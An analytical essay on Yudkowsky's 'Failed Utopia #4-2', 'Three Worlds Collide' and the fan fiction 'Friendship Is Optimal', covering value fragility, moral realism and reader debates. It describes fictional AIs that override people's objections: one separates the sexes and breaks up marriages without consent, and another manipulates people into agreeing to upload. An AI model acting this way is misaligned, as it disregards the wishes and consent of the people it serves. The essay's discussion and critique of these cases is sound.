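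### Why the AI separates men and women

The AI's reason for dividing the species comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement*. The essay begins with a remark from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky accepts this as a minimum that any grander vision of the future should beat, then argues against it. By "catgirl" he means a nonsentient romantic partner of either sex.

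Yudkowsky objected to partners without minds because romance is one of the main kinds of fun that need another person, and perhaps the most complicated thing people do. Someone in love wants the other person to be well and also shares his feelings through sympathy, wincing when he winces. With mindless partners, he thought, people would get the pleasure without any of this, and their most complex enjoyment would become a simple one.

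Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that the sexes had a real problem. A woman must invest nine months in a child while a man may invest a few minutes, and only the woman can be certain that the child is her own. He argued that such conflicts of reproductive interest have left men and women poorly designed to make each other happy. For example, he said, they differ in how often they want sex. He also bet that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than heterosexual ones. A quick web search seemed to support this, he reported, but that is weak evidence.

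He could easily imagine men and women withdrawing to made-to-order partners and becoming two species on opposite sides of the galaxy. He found this "kind of sad", but admitted he could not show why his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who do not share it.

The story carries out this split but makes the verthandi conscious. The one in Stephen's cell insists that she is a person with feelings. Yudkowsky added in the comments that he had imagined them with individual personalities, and that men sometimes reject one and move on. The essay's main objection, that a partner without a mind makes love too simple, therefore does not apply to them. The way she came to exist is still objectionable, because the AI has created a person whose prospects depend on Stephen getting over his wife. She looks at him with pity and "guilty triumph".

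Yudkowsky was willing to bet that a few small psychological changes in both sexes could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population, while people went on loving someone who was not designed for them. The programmer in the story has forbidden all changes to the mind, including these. This ban is his most important precaution, and it drives the AI to the more drastic solution.

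### The criticism of how the story treats sex and gender

Less Wrong ran the story again in 2013, and a reader objected that its author seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that people want the other sex only for romance. The reader wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. Stephen mentions no female colleague or friend, and the supposedly superintelligent AI never considers that he might have any.

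Defenders replied that the AI does not speak for Yudkowsky, and that its blind spot is part of why the utopia fails. They added that the scene lasts about ten minutes, which Stephen spends in shock and grief, and that more characters would have weakened it. Another commenter thought the AI could dismiss the complaint by asking whether Stephen would miss friends he had never met.

The defence works better for Stephen than for the AI. A man who has just lost his wife may well think only of her, and the AI does mention his daughter. But the AI is supposed to be right about happiness, and its claim that the sexes suit each other badly is Yudkowsky's own view in the essay, so the critic can fairly attribute that part of the plot to him. The AI predicts that the separation will make everyone considerably happier, which is hard to believe if family and friends of the other sex matter as much to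 happiness as most people think.

The treatment of gay and bisexual people also leaves a gap in the plot, because separating men from women does not keep a gay man away from other men. One commenter worked out that if the AI needed to keep people apart from their potential partners, each gay person would need their own planet.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

When Stephen protests that he does not want any of this, the AI replies that it understands him fully. It also knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the result, but it says it "was not programmed to care."

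The programmer had a respectable reason for not requiring consent. He knew that people are often mistaken about what will make them happy, and an AI that obeyed every objection could never correct such a mistake. The AI says that Stephen is not really mistaken, but it disregards his objection because that objection is not on its list of prohibitions.

The AI uses its knowledge of human wishes just as it uses its knowledge of Martian soil, to work out how to make people happy. A con man may likewise understand a widow's hopes better than her children do, and use that understanding to rob her. The AI accepts the word "evil" as a description of itself. It does not claim to be trapped by its programming, since it has no wish to be different.

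The post *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?* questions whether anyone would make this mistake. It suggests that the programmer should have told the AI to reprogram itself as people would have wished had they known the consequences. That instruction does not seem beyond an AI that could evidently understand happiness and 107 precautions, even though the programmer had to give his instructions before it was intelligent enough to understand them. The post concludes that the scenario is possible but unlikely, because someone would have to do nearly all the work correctly and then make one very stupid mistake. It treats an AI with superhuman skill at hacking and war planning but a poor grasp of what people want as the greater danger.

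This is a strong objection to the plot, though the missing instruction is harder to state than it looks. A commenter on the story suggested wishing for a future in which he would not regret having made the wish. Someone replied that the genie would remove his capacity for regret. The first commenter explained that he meant the judgement of his present self, fully informed about the future. Another commenter answered that no human mind could absorb that much information, so the AI would first have to enhance a simulated copy of him. It would then have to decide which changes left the copy's judgement recognisably his, and a mistake there would be as irreversible as the programmer's.

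Developers no longer write out an AI's goals in this way. They train a system on human text, then adjust it by rewarding the behaviour they want. As Carlsmith noted, such a system learns human concepts early, so giving it instructions it can understand is much less of a problem than it was for the programmer in the story. But the system may still not care about what it understands, and it has no written list of goals for anyone to check. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each preference an AI picks up will be distorted by its others. They compare this with people who want to preserve nature but, given enough power, would probably stop insect larvae from eating their hosts alive, or at least supply an anaesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would, they argue, likewise want to edit them. The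 AI in the story leaves minds alone because of a rule that it follows exactly, and today's training methods do not provide rules like that.

### How well the story fits the fragility of value

The new world serves some human values well and discards others.

| What people value | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Health and long life | Nobody ages, and injuries heal |
| Safety | Guards in the air prevent killing |
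| Pleasure | The AI increases the body's capacity for it |
| Challenge | People have to rebuild science and technology |
| Romantic love | Everyone is offered a partner designed to suit them |
| Promises | The AI breaks up marriages without asking |
| Consent | Objections have no effect until 90% of humanity has asked the AI to die |
| Family and friends of the other sex | People cannot reach them for decades |
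| A shared society | Men and women live far apart |

On this evidence, a future without several things that people care about deeply is still far from worthless, and some readers said they would gladly live in it. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* singles out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the expected value of the future. Stephen still has all three because the AI was not allowed to touch his mind. The fragility thesis is not that every loss is fatal, so the story is consistent with the thesis but is not an example of it.

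The story better illustrates the complexity of value. The programmer thought that the wish for happiness contained all other wishes, but it does not contain Stephen's promise to Helen, which he also values. The story also bears on how hard an AI optimises. The AI does not dispute that Stephen was happily married, but it broke up the marriage because he could be happier still. An AI that settled for a good result could have cured his ageing and left him at home.

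The outcome is as good as it is partly because the AI gets some things right that, by the fragility argument, it should get wrong. For example, it takes "people" to mean human beings much as they are now. A machine that maximised happiness might prefer to make the smallest and least resource-intensive minds that can feel it, a possibility Arbital has to assume away for its own example. Yudkowsky told commenters that the story was not supposed to be "probable or attainable", and that he thought most programmers who made mistakes this stupid would kill everyone.

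## Whether the failed utopia counts as a failure

In "Failed Utopia #4-2", nearly nine in ten people ask the AI to die almost as soon as they learn what it has done. Many readers who commented on the story told Yudkowsky they would have kept its world, although he had called it "failed" in the title.

### The poll and the comments

Tomasz Wegrzanowski asked whether the utopia had really failed or whether Yudkowsky was a Luddite, afraid of any strange future. He called the utopia "an epic improvement compared to what we have now" and suggested one change, making the verthandi catgirls. A reader called Dentin agreed and struggled to think of reasons not to prefer that world to this one.

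One commenter ran a "quick poll", asking readers to choose between the AI's world and an Earth kept at 2009 standards of living "by magic" forever, including old age and death, third-world poverty and limited human intelligence. Almost nobody voted. The reply closest to a vote, "Yes. Yes I would", probably answers a different question, whether anyone would rather play the card game Magic: The Gathering than have sex.

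Elsewhere in the thread, which has more than 260 comments and runs into the 2020s, some people compared the AI's world with the present and chose between them. Not counting Yudkowsky, at least eight favoured the AI's world and two clearly refused it. At least half a dozen others said that it did not sound bad, without saying what they were comparing it with, and several more objected to some part of it but gave no overall verdict.

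These figures show that approval was common among people who chose to comment, and little else. A reader who agreed with the title had less reason to write than one who thought it wrong. The blog's readers were also unusual. One commenter remarked that the story's rewards, such as agelessness and an ideal partner, would appeal especially to "immortality-obsessed transhumanists", hedonists and single people. (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human life and abilities.)

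The two people who refused did so largely because of things the AI had not taken into account. Doug, the Magic player, would have missed the game, the internet and long evenings of video games with his friends. The other said his possessions were part of who he was, and that by taking them, along with his wife and friends, the AI had "quite nearly killed" him. Others pointed to relationships that romance could not replace. A commenter in their twenties or thirties expected to still care about their father in a few decades, and saw no reason a perfect partner on another planet would change that.

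Some readers who liked the AI's world could not understand why almost everyone in the story wanted the AI dead. One guessed that the AI had broken up a fulfilling relationship for perhaps 10% of people, and that the other 80% were "knee-jerk luddites". In the 2013 discussion, a commenter noticed that the 89.8% of the species who wanted the AI dead must include many children, and suggested that the AI might have secretly left the children to die on Earth. The story makes this unlikely, because the AI tells Stephen that his daughter is well and that it was made never to want to lie. Someone replied with a simpler explanation, that children taken from their families would also be very upset.

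### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky had expected people to disagree with him about Utopia in the abstract, but he found these particular disagreements "a bit shocking". He wondered whether readers were trying too hard to be contrarian, and whether the people defending this world would have attacked it just as fiercely if he had called the story "Successful Utopia #4-2".

He then wondered whether the opposite story, about Stephen's wife Helen and the partner made for her, would have drawn as many comments from women saying that her world was perfectly fine. He called the women's partners "boreana", after David Boreanaz, who played the vampire Angel on television. One woman replied that many women would much prefer "marsterii", after James Marsters, who played a rival vampire.

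Then he asked how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He still suspected they were being contrarian, but he also considered that he might rank this world low only because he had better ones to compare it with. If so, he wanted to know what would happen if he wrote the successful version.

Several readers denied that they were being contrary. One asked how much evidence Yudkowsky would need to give up that suspicion and conclude that he was wrong. Another blamed Yudkowsky's own writing, which had convinced them that much worse outcomes were much more likely. A third thought that people look for a life that is good enough, and that the story's utopia offered existence, self-determination, happiness and meaningful goals, while a universe of paperclips offered none of them.

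Nobody could run the test he had proposed on readers who had already seen the title, and its result would have been hard to interpret anyway. Cold Takes' *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* gives reasons why almost any described utopia puts readers off. It sounds dull because it lacks conflict, it sounds homogeneous because a writer can hardly describe a world of people who all live differently, and anything very unlike the present strikes many people as alien. Readers might therefore attack a "Successful Utopia" without any wish to contradict its author. Years later, one commenter on the story described a reaction close to this to dath ilan, a society Yudkowsky had since invented. The commenter disliked much about it and was unsure whether he meant it as his successful utopia, but would still have moved there.

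Before Yudkowsky's first complaint, another reader had wondered whether Yudkowsky would press a button to create the story's world, given the risks of leaving things as they were. He eventually replied that he probably would, "because right now people are dying", and because it would leave more time to work on a second attempt at Friendly AI. So he agreed with most of the approving readers, who were answering the same question.

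### What Stephen will think later

Hanson wrote that Stephen does not want to be happy on these terms now, but that in two weeks he and everyone else will be "deliriously happy", and asked what Stephen will think after a year or a decade. Someone answered that he would think much like a wirehead, a person whose brain receives pleasure directly, without the events that normally cause it. When a reader called Deskchair asked whether that was a bad thing, the reply was that it was bad not for the wirehead "but for the mind who died to create him."

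The comparison to wireheading does not quite fit the story. The AI has kept its promise not to touch Stephen's mind, and if he becomes happy, it will be about things that really happen to him, such as rebuilding a society and living with someone who is conscious and wants him. A later commenter complained that the comparison stretched the idea of wireheading too far, since people often approve afterwards of things they would have refused beforehand. For example, a small boy who finds girls disgusting does not lose his mind when he grows up and changes his view.

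But no one arranged the boy's surroundings in order to change his opinion. Z. M. Davis, a reader who was horrified by the story and immediately gave twenty dollars to Yudkowsky's institute, thought the worst part was that the superintelligence had done this to the men and women. Another reader had asked what was so bad about separating them for a few decades if they could then choose to reunite. Davis answered that they would not choose to, because the superintelligence had designed their surroundings to make them too happy to want each other back by the time they had reinvented spacecraft.

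Four years later Davis replied to this comment, as an older self lecturing a younger one. The older Davis wrote that the AI's world was not the best future but was better than what we have now, and that politics had kept the younger one from noticing. Davis called it a large Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. It was not a Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off.

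If Stephen approves of his life after ten years, his approval is good evidence that the life is pleasant, and perhaps that his first reaction exaggerated the loss. It is weak evidence about whether the AI was right to make the exchange, since the AI would have secured his approval whether or not it was right. It also doesn't show how much better his life could have been.

### Better than what?

One commenter called the story's world "definitely an improvement" on current life averaged over the whole species, including poor countries, and far better than paperclips. The commenter did not consider it a successful utopia, since it could have been significantly better, but would not call it a failure either, because people were alive and would be happy once they had adjusted.

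To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the present is worth 1, human extinction 0, the AI's world 5, and the best future humanity could achieve 1000.

| Compared with | Value | The AI's world, worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | Better by 5 |
| The present | 1 | Five times as good |
| The best achievable future | 1000 | 0.5% of what was possible |

Wegrzanowski and Dentin compared the story's world with the present, while Yudkowsky's title compares it with the best achievable future. They could therefore disagree about whether "failed" was the right word even if they agreed on every number.

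Another commenter, whom Yudkowsky called Steven, proposed the word "mehtopia" for a future that is much better than our world and much worse than it could have been. Steven doubted that the story's world was good enough to qualify. He argued that people whose bodies heal from any injury could still abuse one another badly, and he was not keen on a space race against a planet of regenerating vampires. Yudkowsky liked the word and applied it to the story anyway.

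None of the three comparisons settles whether to press the button, because the alternative to the AI's world is whatever would happen otherwise. A regular called wedrifid wrote that the story's world fails as a utopia but may still be better than the future we can expect. The poll had ruled this comparison out by using magic to hold Earth at 2009. That Earth can neither destroy itself nor improve, so the AI's world wins by 5 to 1.

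Suppose instead that humanity, left alone, has a 10% chance of reaching the best future and otherwise goes extinct. Its prospects are then worth 0.1 × 1000 = 100, so trading them for a permanent world worth 5 loses 95% of the expected value. The trade is worthwhile only if the chance of the best future is below 0.5%.

But the AI in the story shuts itself down, so its world need not be permanent. If ageless people with plenty of time would have a 20% chance of getting things right at the second attempt, their future is worth at least 0.2 × 1000 = 200, and pressing the button doubles the value of the future. This calculation makes sense of Yudkowsky's remark about having longer to work on Friendly AI. He could think the story's world would be miserable if it were permanent and still want it as a step toward a better one.

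How safe that bet is depends on details the story leaves open. One reader pointed out that the guards in the air might not prevent someone from building another superintelligence. In that case the danger of extinction would return, though many living people would remember what the first mistake had done to them. The reader added that this memory might also make them overconfident.

### Friendship and ponies

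A similar disagreement arose over *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 fan fiction story by Iceman based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. In the story, according to the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and a studio builds an AI, Celest-A.I., to play the game's princess. The AI has one drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and it may do so only with their consent.

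People who agree have their minds copied into a computer, where they live in the world of the cartoon. Their consent offers little protection because, as the same wiki points out, the AI understands human psychology so well and has so much influence over events that it could get almost anyone to agree. Unlike the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2", which ignores objections, the AI in Iceman's story makes sure that people stop objecting.

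The story is a purer example of a near miss than "Failed Utopia #4-2". A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum about another science-fiction setting, calls it a perfect example of what happens when a designer gets only the tiniest part wrong. The post describes the AI's creation of thinking beings to satisfy the values of others as especially horrifying. Stephen's AI made the verthandi for the same purpose.

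According to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. Yudkowsky also found it horrifying. Four years after "Failed Utopia #4-2" appeared, a commenter on it was puzzled, like several others before, by his distaste for the ponies' world and asked to see the better one he had in mind.

In the discussion under *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI*, one commenter explained why the pony world had seemed a utopia. It preserved much of what the commenter valued, many of its people seemed satisfied, and the commenter would choose it over the present world. The commenter added that this was different from calling it the best possible world. Someone who makes that distinction can accept everything horrifying in the story and still want to live there.

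Iceman now thinks such an AI is less likely to be built, though this doesn't affect whether the pony world would be good or bad. In a 2023 blog post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman argued that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, don't draw up many plans and choose the highest-scoring one. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, also gave good answers when someone asked it what people want, which suggested to Iceman that giving an AI human values might be much easier than the story had assumed.

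### How small the target is

On the invented scale, the AI's world is worth 5 and the best future is worth 1000, so the AI has reached only 0.5% of the best. If the best achievable future were worth 10, the AI would have reached half of it, and "failed" would sound harsh. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue for a long scale in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of a series from the research organisation Forethought on whether to work on improving the future or only on making sure that there is one.

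The series distinguishes Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of nearly zero value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think survival isn't the only thing worth working on, because only a narrow range of the likely futures captures most of the value that people could achieve. They compare humanity to an expedition sailing for a small island, which it is less likely to reach than a big one.

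One reason is that a society can be prosperous and content while committing a moral catastrophe it does not recognise. The story's world may be an example, since the AI created billions of its people to suit someone else. A commenter in 2013 said that making conscious beings for a purpose left a very bad taste. If doing so is a serious wrong, the AI committed it billions of times, and the happy inhabitants would be badly placed to notice.

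A second reason is that the parts of a good future may multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future whose value is again a product, this time of many factors, each between zero and one. If there are ten factors and a future scores 59% on each, its value is 0.59 to the tenth power, or about 0.5% of the maximum. Unlike Yudkowsky's three minds, this future has no missing factor, but it still loses almost all of its value because it is mediocre in many respects.

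How narrow the target is also depends on the moral view. The essay calls a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and it separates views on which value can grow without limit from views on which it has a ceiling. Someone who thinks that twice as many good lives are twice as good will see two happy planets as a tiny part of what the galaxies could hold, but a person who thinks a few billion long and happy lives are already close to the ceiling will find much less wrong with Stephen's new home.

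The main objection, made in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, is that multiplying factors between zero and one can never produce a negative number, yet a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing. On a scale from −1000 to 1000, a world worth 5 is a little above the middle, and preventing the worst futures might matter more than turning good ones into the best. This is a serious fault in the model, but the best futures may be rare however bad the worst ones are, so the claim about the target can survive it. The same critic also thinks that MacAskill understates what follows from his model. With hundreds of factors, the best future might be worth 10²⁰ times as much as the average one, and even very difficult work on improving the average could then matter more than work on survival.

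People can still hit a small target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. The chance of a near-best future therefore depends on whether people will know what to aim for, want it, and be able to work towards it. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is doubt about how much anyone can do to improve Flourishing.

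In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that his own essay's way of measuring futures could mislead readers. A future with only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow, he wrote, because our own world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth". An unconscious universe would contain nothing good for anyone, while a world like Stephen's could contain billions of long and happy lives, yet both might score close to zero against the best achievable future.

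## The Babyeaters and the meaning of "good"

*Three Worlds Collide* is, in Yudkowsky's words, "a story of an impossible outcome, where AI never worked", so it has no machine like the one that moved Stephen Grass to Mars. Molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom, never worked either, and biotechnology worked only partly. Humanity has survived anyway and travels faster than light through starlines, wormholes that open near stars. People who meet aliens have to decide for themselves what to do about them, because there is no superintelligence to consult or obey.

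The meeting happens at a nova, an exploding star that a human research ship has come to investigate. A council of officers, known mostly by their job titles, runs the ship, with a man named Akon as chair. The Xenopsychologist had practised ordinary psychology for more than a century before suddenly becoming humanity's leading expert on alien minds. The Ship's Confessor guards the crew's sanity and takes no side in its moral decisions.

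An alien ship has also come to see the nova. It leaves its shields down and transmits what seems to be a large part of its library. The crew's translation program, with 70% confidence, renders part of the first greeting as "you have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies", and the officers laugh.

A day later, the crew has read enough of the library to stop laughing. The aliens are tall, crystalline, insect-like creatures, and many pictures show adults chasing tiny figures and eating them. The crew calls the species the Babyeaters, though "preteens" would be a better translation than "babies". Adult brains are so small and dense that children already have full-sized ones, so the children can talk, and they protest as their parents swallow them. A parent may have a hundred children, and one survives. Once the Babyeaters had the technology, they could have altered themselves to bear a single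 child, but they chose not to because they regard the killing, or winnowing, as the holiest thing in life.

### How eating children became a virtue

In the first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the Xenopsychologist works out how such a species could have evolved. Its ancestors produced hundreds of offspring in a spawning season, as many fish do. When they were about as clever as chimpanzees, they took up a kind of farming, tending crystal for food. Adults formed tribes to guard their crystal, and each tribe kept its young in a pen and fed them there, but there was never enough crystal for them all.

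Each parent gained by putting more children in the shared pen, because more of its own were then likely to survive, even though the crowding left every child hungrier. But the tribe raised more adults if it killed most of the children early and fed the rest properly. Natural selection rarely favours this kind of restraint among animals that are not close relatives, because a cheat who spares its own young benefits while harming the others, so cheats multiply. The exception is a group that punishes cheating, as the Babyeaters' ancestors did. They treated a parent who hid a child, or went easy on its own children, as human tribes treat a traitor.

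This was their first great rule, and they evolved emotions that enforced it. As their societies grew more complicated, evolution put the same emotions to new uses, including honour, friendship and loyalty to the tribe. The Babyeaters therefore have many human virtues, but theirs evolved from what the Xenopsychologist calls "the emotional circuitry of infanticide".

A reader whom Yudkowsky called Carl thought this history very improbable. He imagined a tribe whose adults put 90% of their effort into breeding and 10% into the common food supply, producing 5,000 children when they can feed only 30. If the tribe instead punished adults who grew too little food, it could turn the effort wasted on the other 4,970 children into crystal, raise more adults and exterminate its neighbours. Punishment strong enough to enforce the eating of children should therefore have made most of it unnecessary. Yudkowsky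 replied that infants might need very few resources compared with growing children, and that evolution often misses seemingly simple improvements. He also pointed out that ants police one another's breeding although they are not perfectly related. But he admitted that he "wrote the bottom line first", meaning that he needed baby-eating aliens and then looked for a history that would produce them. The account is therefore no evidence that such species are common, but the argument about the word "good" only needs them to be possible.

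### Why argument fails

The Xenopsychologist reports that the Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children". This explains the strange greeting. The aliens had noticed that the humans held their fire and concluded that the humans were good. They may also have believed that the humans ate babies, since they did not distinguish between the two ideas.

When one officer, the Lady Sensory, asks whether the crew could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong, the Confessor answers gently that he does not think it works that way. The Xenopsychologist adds that success might be worse than failure, because a Babyeater who came to believe that its species had committed a crime of this size would want to hunt down and exterminate the whole species.

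The Babyeaters send the humans a long poem arguing, from what they take to be universal principles, that humans should eat their own young. One argument is that producing many children and killing most of them speeds up evolution, which helps a species to last. The Lord Pilot asks whether they have ever tried to speed it up further by having thousands of children instead of hundreds. They never have, though they easily could. The Xenopsychologist remarks that they were eating babies millions of years before they knew what evolution was, so evolution cannot be their real reason.

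Akon admits that he had been considering a similar message to the aliens. The Xenopsychologist doubts that anyone could persuade them that eating babies was "not a babyeating thing". Her joke depends on a theory about moral words that Yudkowsky had developed on the blog the previous summer.

### Pebbles and prime numbers

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (10 August 2008) is a parable about a species that cares above all about arranging pebbles in heaps of the correct size. The Pebblesorters feel that 23 and 29 are correct but cannot explain why. Long ago, a leader named Biko proclaimed 91 correct, and his followers built many heaps of that size. Later generations scattered them with some regret. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19.

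A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, so heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are incorrect. Yudkowsky never states this rule, and at least one reader missed it until another commenter mentioned it.

In the parable, 91 was not prime even when everyone admired it, so the Heap Relativists, a group of cynical philosophers, are wrong to claim that it merely went out of fashion. Yudkowsky thinks "good" works the same way for humans. It refers to one particular standard, far more complicated than primeness, which people apply by intuition and cannot write down. They can misjudge what meets it, as the followers of Biko did, and they can correct their mistakes. If a drug made everybody enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still fail the standard.

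Someone who discovers the Pebblesorters' rule does not start sorting pebbles. A commenter argued that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters meant prime numbers, so if programmed to make "correct" heaps, it would never make one of 8. Another answered that the first commenter was also smart enough to tell that 8 is incorrect, and asked whether he would dedicate his life to heaps. Pebblesorters ask whether a heap is prime and humans ask whether an act is good, and each can understand the other's question without caring about the answer.

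On this view, the Babyeaters are asking whether something is "babyeating", to use the Xenopsychologist's word, rather than whether it is good, and they usually get the answer right. Yudkowsky holds that eating children is wrong wherever anyone does it, just as 91 is not prime on any planet. A relativist would say instead that it is right for the Babyeaters and wrong for us. The Babyeaters could learn that it is wrong, in the human sense of the word, and go on doing it with a clear conscience.

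### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons also used an imagined society to study moral words, but they drew the opposite lesson. They argued against a theory they found in the work of Richard Boyd and David Brink. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) compares this theory with a familiar account of the word "water". People talked about water long before chemistry, yet the word referred to H₂O all along, because H₂O governed how they used it. In the same way, according to the theory, "good" refers to whatever natural property governs our use of that word.

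Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes hold a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants call it "water", but their word means something different from ours. Moral Twin Earth applies the idea to ethics. Daniel Muñoz gives a simple version in an MIT philosophy term paper. Suppose pleasure governs our use of "good", and beauty governs the same-sounding word on the other planet. Muñoz says that only pleasure is good, and his twin denies it. If the theory is right, the two are talking past each other, like citizens of different countries who argue over whether "the national president" is a crook. Yet they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons call a theory of meaning chauvinistic if it ties a word so tightly to one group's usage that it erases real disagreements, and they reject this one for that reason.

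Yudkowsky's account differs from Boyd's in detail but is open to the same objection. The novella itself supplies good evidence for the objection. The Babyeaters evidently think they disagree with the humans, since they compose a long argument to change the humans' minds. The Confessor insists that somebody read it because they wrote it honestly. The Xenopsychologist also translates their word as "good". Her only ground for that translation is the word's role in Babyeater life, where it marks what they praise, demand of one another and kill to enforce. If that role is enough to make it a word for "good", then the Babyeaters and the crew share a concept and apply it in opposite ways.

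Yudkowsky's side has a good reply. If two people disagree about whether a lake contains H₂O, at least one of them has a false belief, and a test could show which. But the crew and the Babyeaters could agree about every fact, including how much the children suffer, correct every error in their reasoning, and still be just as opposed. Anyone who says the aliens are mistaken has to say what the mistake is. The two sides may seem to disagree because they are in conflict over what to do, as two heirs who both want the family house can be in conflict even if neither believes anything false.

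Some philosophers accept this conclusion about Moral Twin Earth. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics advise defenders of the theory to admit that the two speakers do not really disagree, whatever our intuitions suggest. Janice Dowell, whose objection Muñoz discusses, denies that the intuition has any "probative value". Knowing her own language gives a speaker little authority over what words mean in a language that nobody speaks. By this standard, a reader's intuitions about what the Babyeaters mean are also weak evidence. Horgan and Timmons have defended the intuition, for instance in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, their reply to Jorn Sonderholm. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord judges the argument "in the end mistaken" but a serious challenge to views like his own.

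In *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism* (2000), Horgan and Timmons hold that moral judgements are genuine beliefs but do not describe moral facts. Despite their different theories of meaning, neither they nor Yudkowsky would say that the Babyeaters have overlooked a fact. Yudkowsky differs from them over whether the aliens and the crew are using the same concept.

Readers react differently to these examples partly because some are closer to human life than others. Hardly anyone feels that a person who doesn't care about heaps of pebbles has a moral disagreement with the Pebblesorters. Muñoz and his twin sound like two people having an ordinary argument, because humans value both pleasure and beauty. The Babyeaters fall in between, since they know guilt, sacrifice and loyalty but attach them to something monstrous. They are a harder case for Yudkowsky's theory than the Pebblesorter parable he had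 used to explain it.

Some readers thought the aliens were simply wrong. The novelist Peter Watts praised the story on his blog in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, and a reader there argued that the Babyeaters' upbringing had made them incapable of judging their own morality objectively. He held that someone who could feel everybody's experience without bias would side with the children, and he suggested making the adults feel the children's agony. Watts answered that it is dangerous to treat one's own culture's baseline as a universal standard. The remedy might also fail because Babyeater parents already love their children and regard overcoming that love as the whole point of the sacrifice.

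### One difference or many

A commenter on the first part of "Three Worlds Collide" wrote that the Babyeaters' morality really differs from ours only in how old an individual must be before society counts its life as valuable. Much in the story supports this view. The Babyeaters value honour, friendship, art and knowledge, and they mourn their children. Their word for what is right guides their lives the way our word is supposed to guide ours.

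This difference spreads to the Babyeaters' other values. Their tribes survived by punishing merciful parents and came to see mercy itself as an offence. They write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol, and they have no concept of forgiveness. They assume that anyone who lets a wrongdoer off is protecting an ally, wants the wrongdoer as a puppet, or is too lazy or cowardly to take revenge, and they punish him for it.

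One reader wondered how any society could last without forgiveness, since people need some way to end a cycle of revenge. Others answered that the Babyeaters ended each feud by exterminating the losing side and its allies. Their wars stopped only after they adopted the scientific method, which gave them the idea of a reasonable mistake. They could then spare people who had reasoned well from too little evidence, because they no longer counted this as mercy. Many thought the new idea immoral, and in the last war the users of science killed everyone else. Since then the Babyeaters have lived in peace and executed only individual heretics.

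The Babyeaters also interpret human history by their own customs. They quote Adolf Hitler among the human authorities in favour of sacrifice and loyalty. On their planet, people would kill and eat any politician they came to regard as bad, so the Babyeaters assume that a man the humans put in charge must have been respectable.

A single cause can change many values, just as a shift in one vowel can change the pronunciation of thousands of words. The Babyeaters' values differ from ours in many ways, but those differences all come from one cause. The Babyeaters are therefore not a case of one altered dimension in the sense of *Value is Fragile*, because their other values changed too. Removing the original difference would not make them a species like us either. When the Pilot proposes altering the Babyeaters' genes so that they bear one child at a time, the Xenopsychologist objects that the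 altered Babyeaters would grow up loathing themselves, and that it would be kinder to kill them.

This gives some support to the fear of near misses, since a small departure early in the making of a mind may spread to almost everything in it. It also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's own examples. If human values are as tangled together as the Babyeaters' are, a mind with every human value except boredom may be almost impossible to produce, even if it is easy to describe.

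### Worse than paperclips?

Watts called the Babyeaters' civilisation "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral". A future of this kind is not empty, because it contains friendship, literature and centuries without war. Before the winnowing, the children play, explore and try out ideas, much as human children do.

The Pilot says that the Babyeaters kill ten children each year for every living adult. The Ship's Engineer finds that a swallowed child takes about a month to die, probably in great pain, because its brain is a nugget of hard crystal that resists digestion. If the deaths are spread evenly over the year, about five children are dying this way at any moment for every six adults alive.

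Yudkowsky told readers that he did not mean the Babyeaters to be completely evil, but that he would choose a universe of paperclips over theirs, as long as the paperclip maker was not simulating any conscious beings. If paperclips are worth nothing, his choice implies that the Babyeaters' world is worse than nothing. In *Value is Fragile*, a missing value leaves the future almost worthless, whereas the Babyeaters' world has much of what makes a future good but is ruined by something terrible happening in it. If Yudkowsky's choice is right, a future close to human values can be worse than one with nothing of value in it.

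Carl disagreed and preferred the Babyeaters to paperclips. Another commenter would rather have been a Babyeater than see the universe turned into paperclips, and thought this showed that human morality was less unified than Yudkowsky believed. Richard Hollerith went further and regarded suffering as unimportant because it is only subjective experience. He could imagine nothing more evil than a superintelligence that packed all the matter it could reach into giant black holes, permanently destroying the universe's potential. Yudkowsky told Hollerith that he was now as strange as one of Yudkowsky's own aliens.

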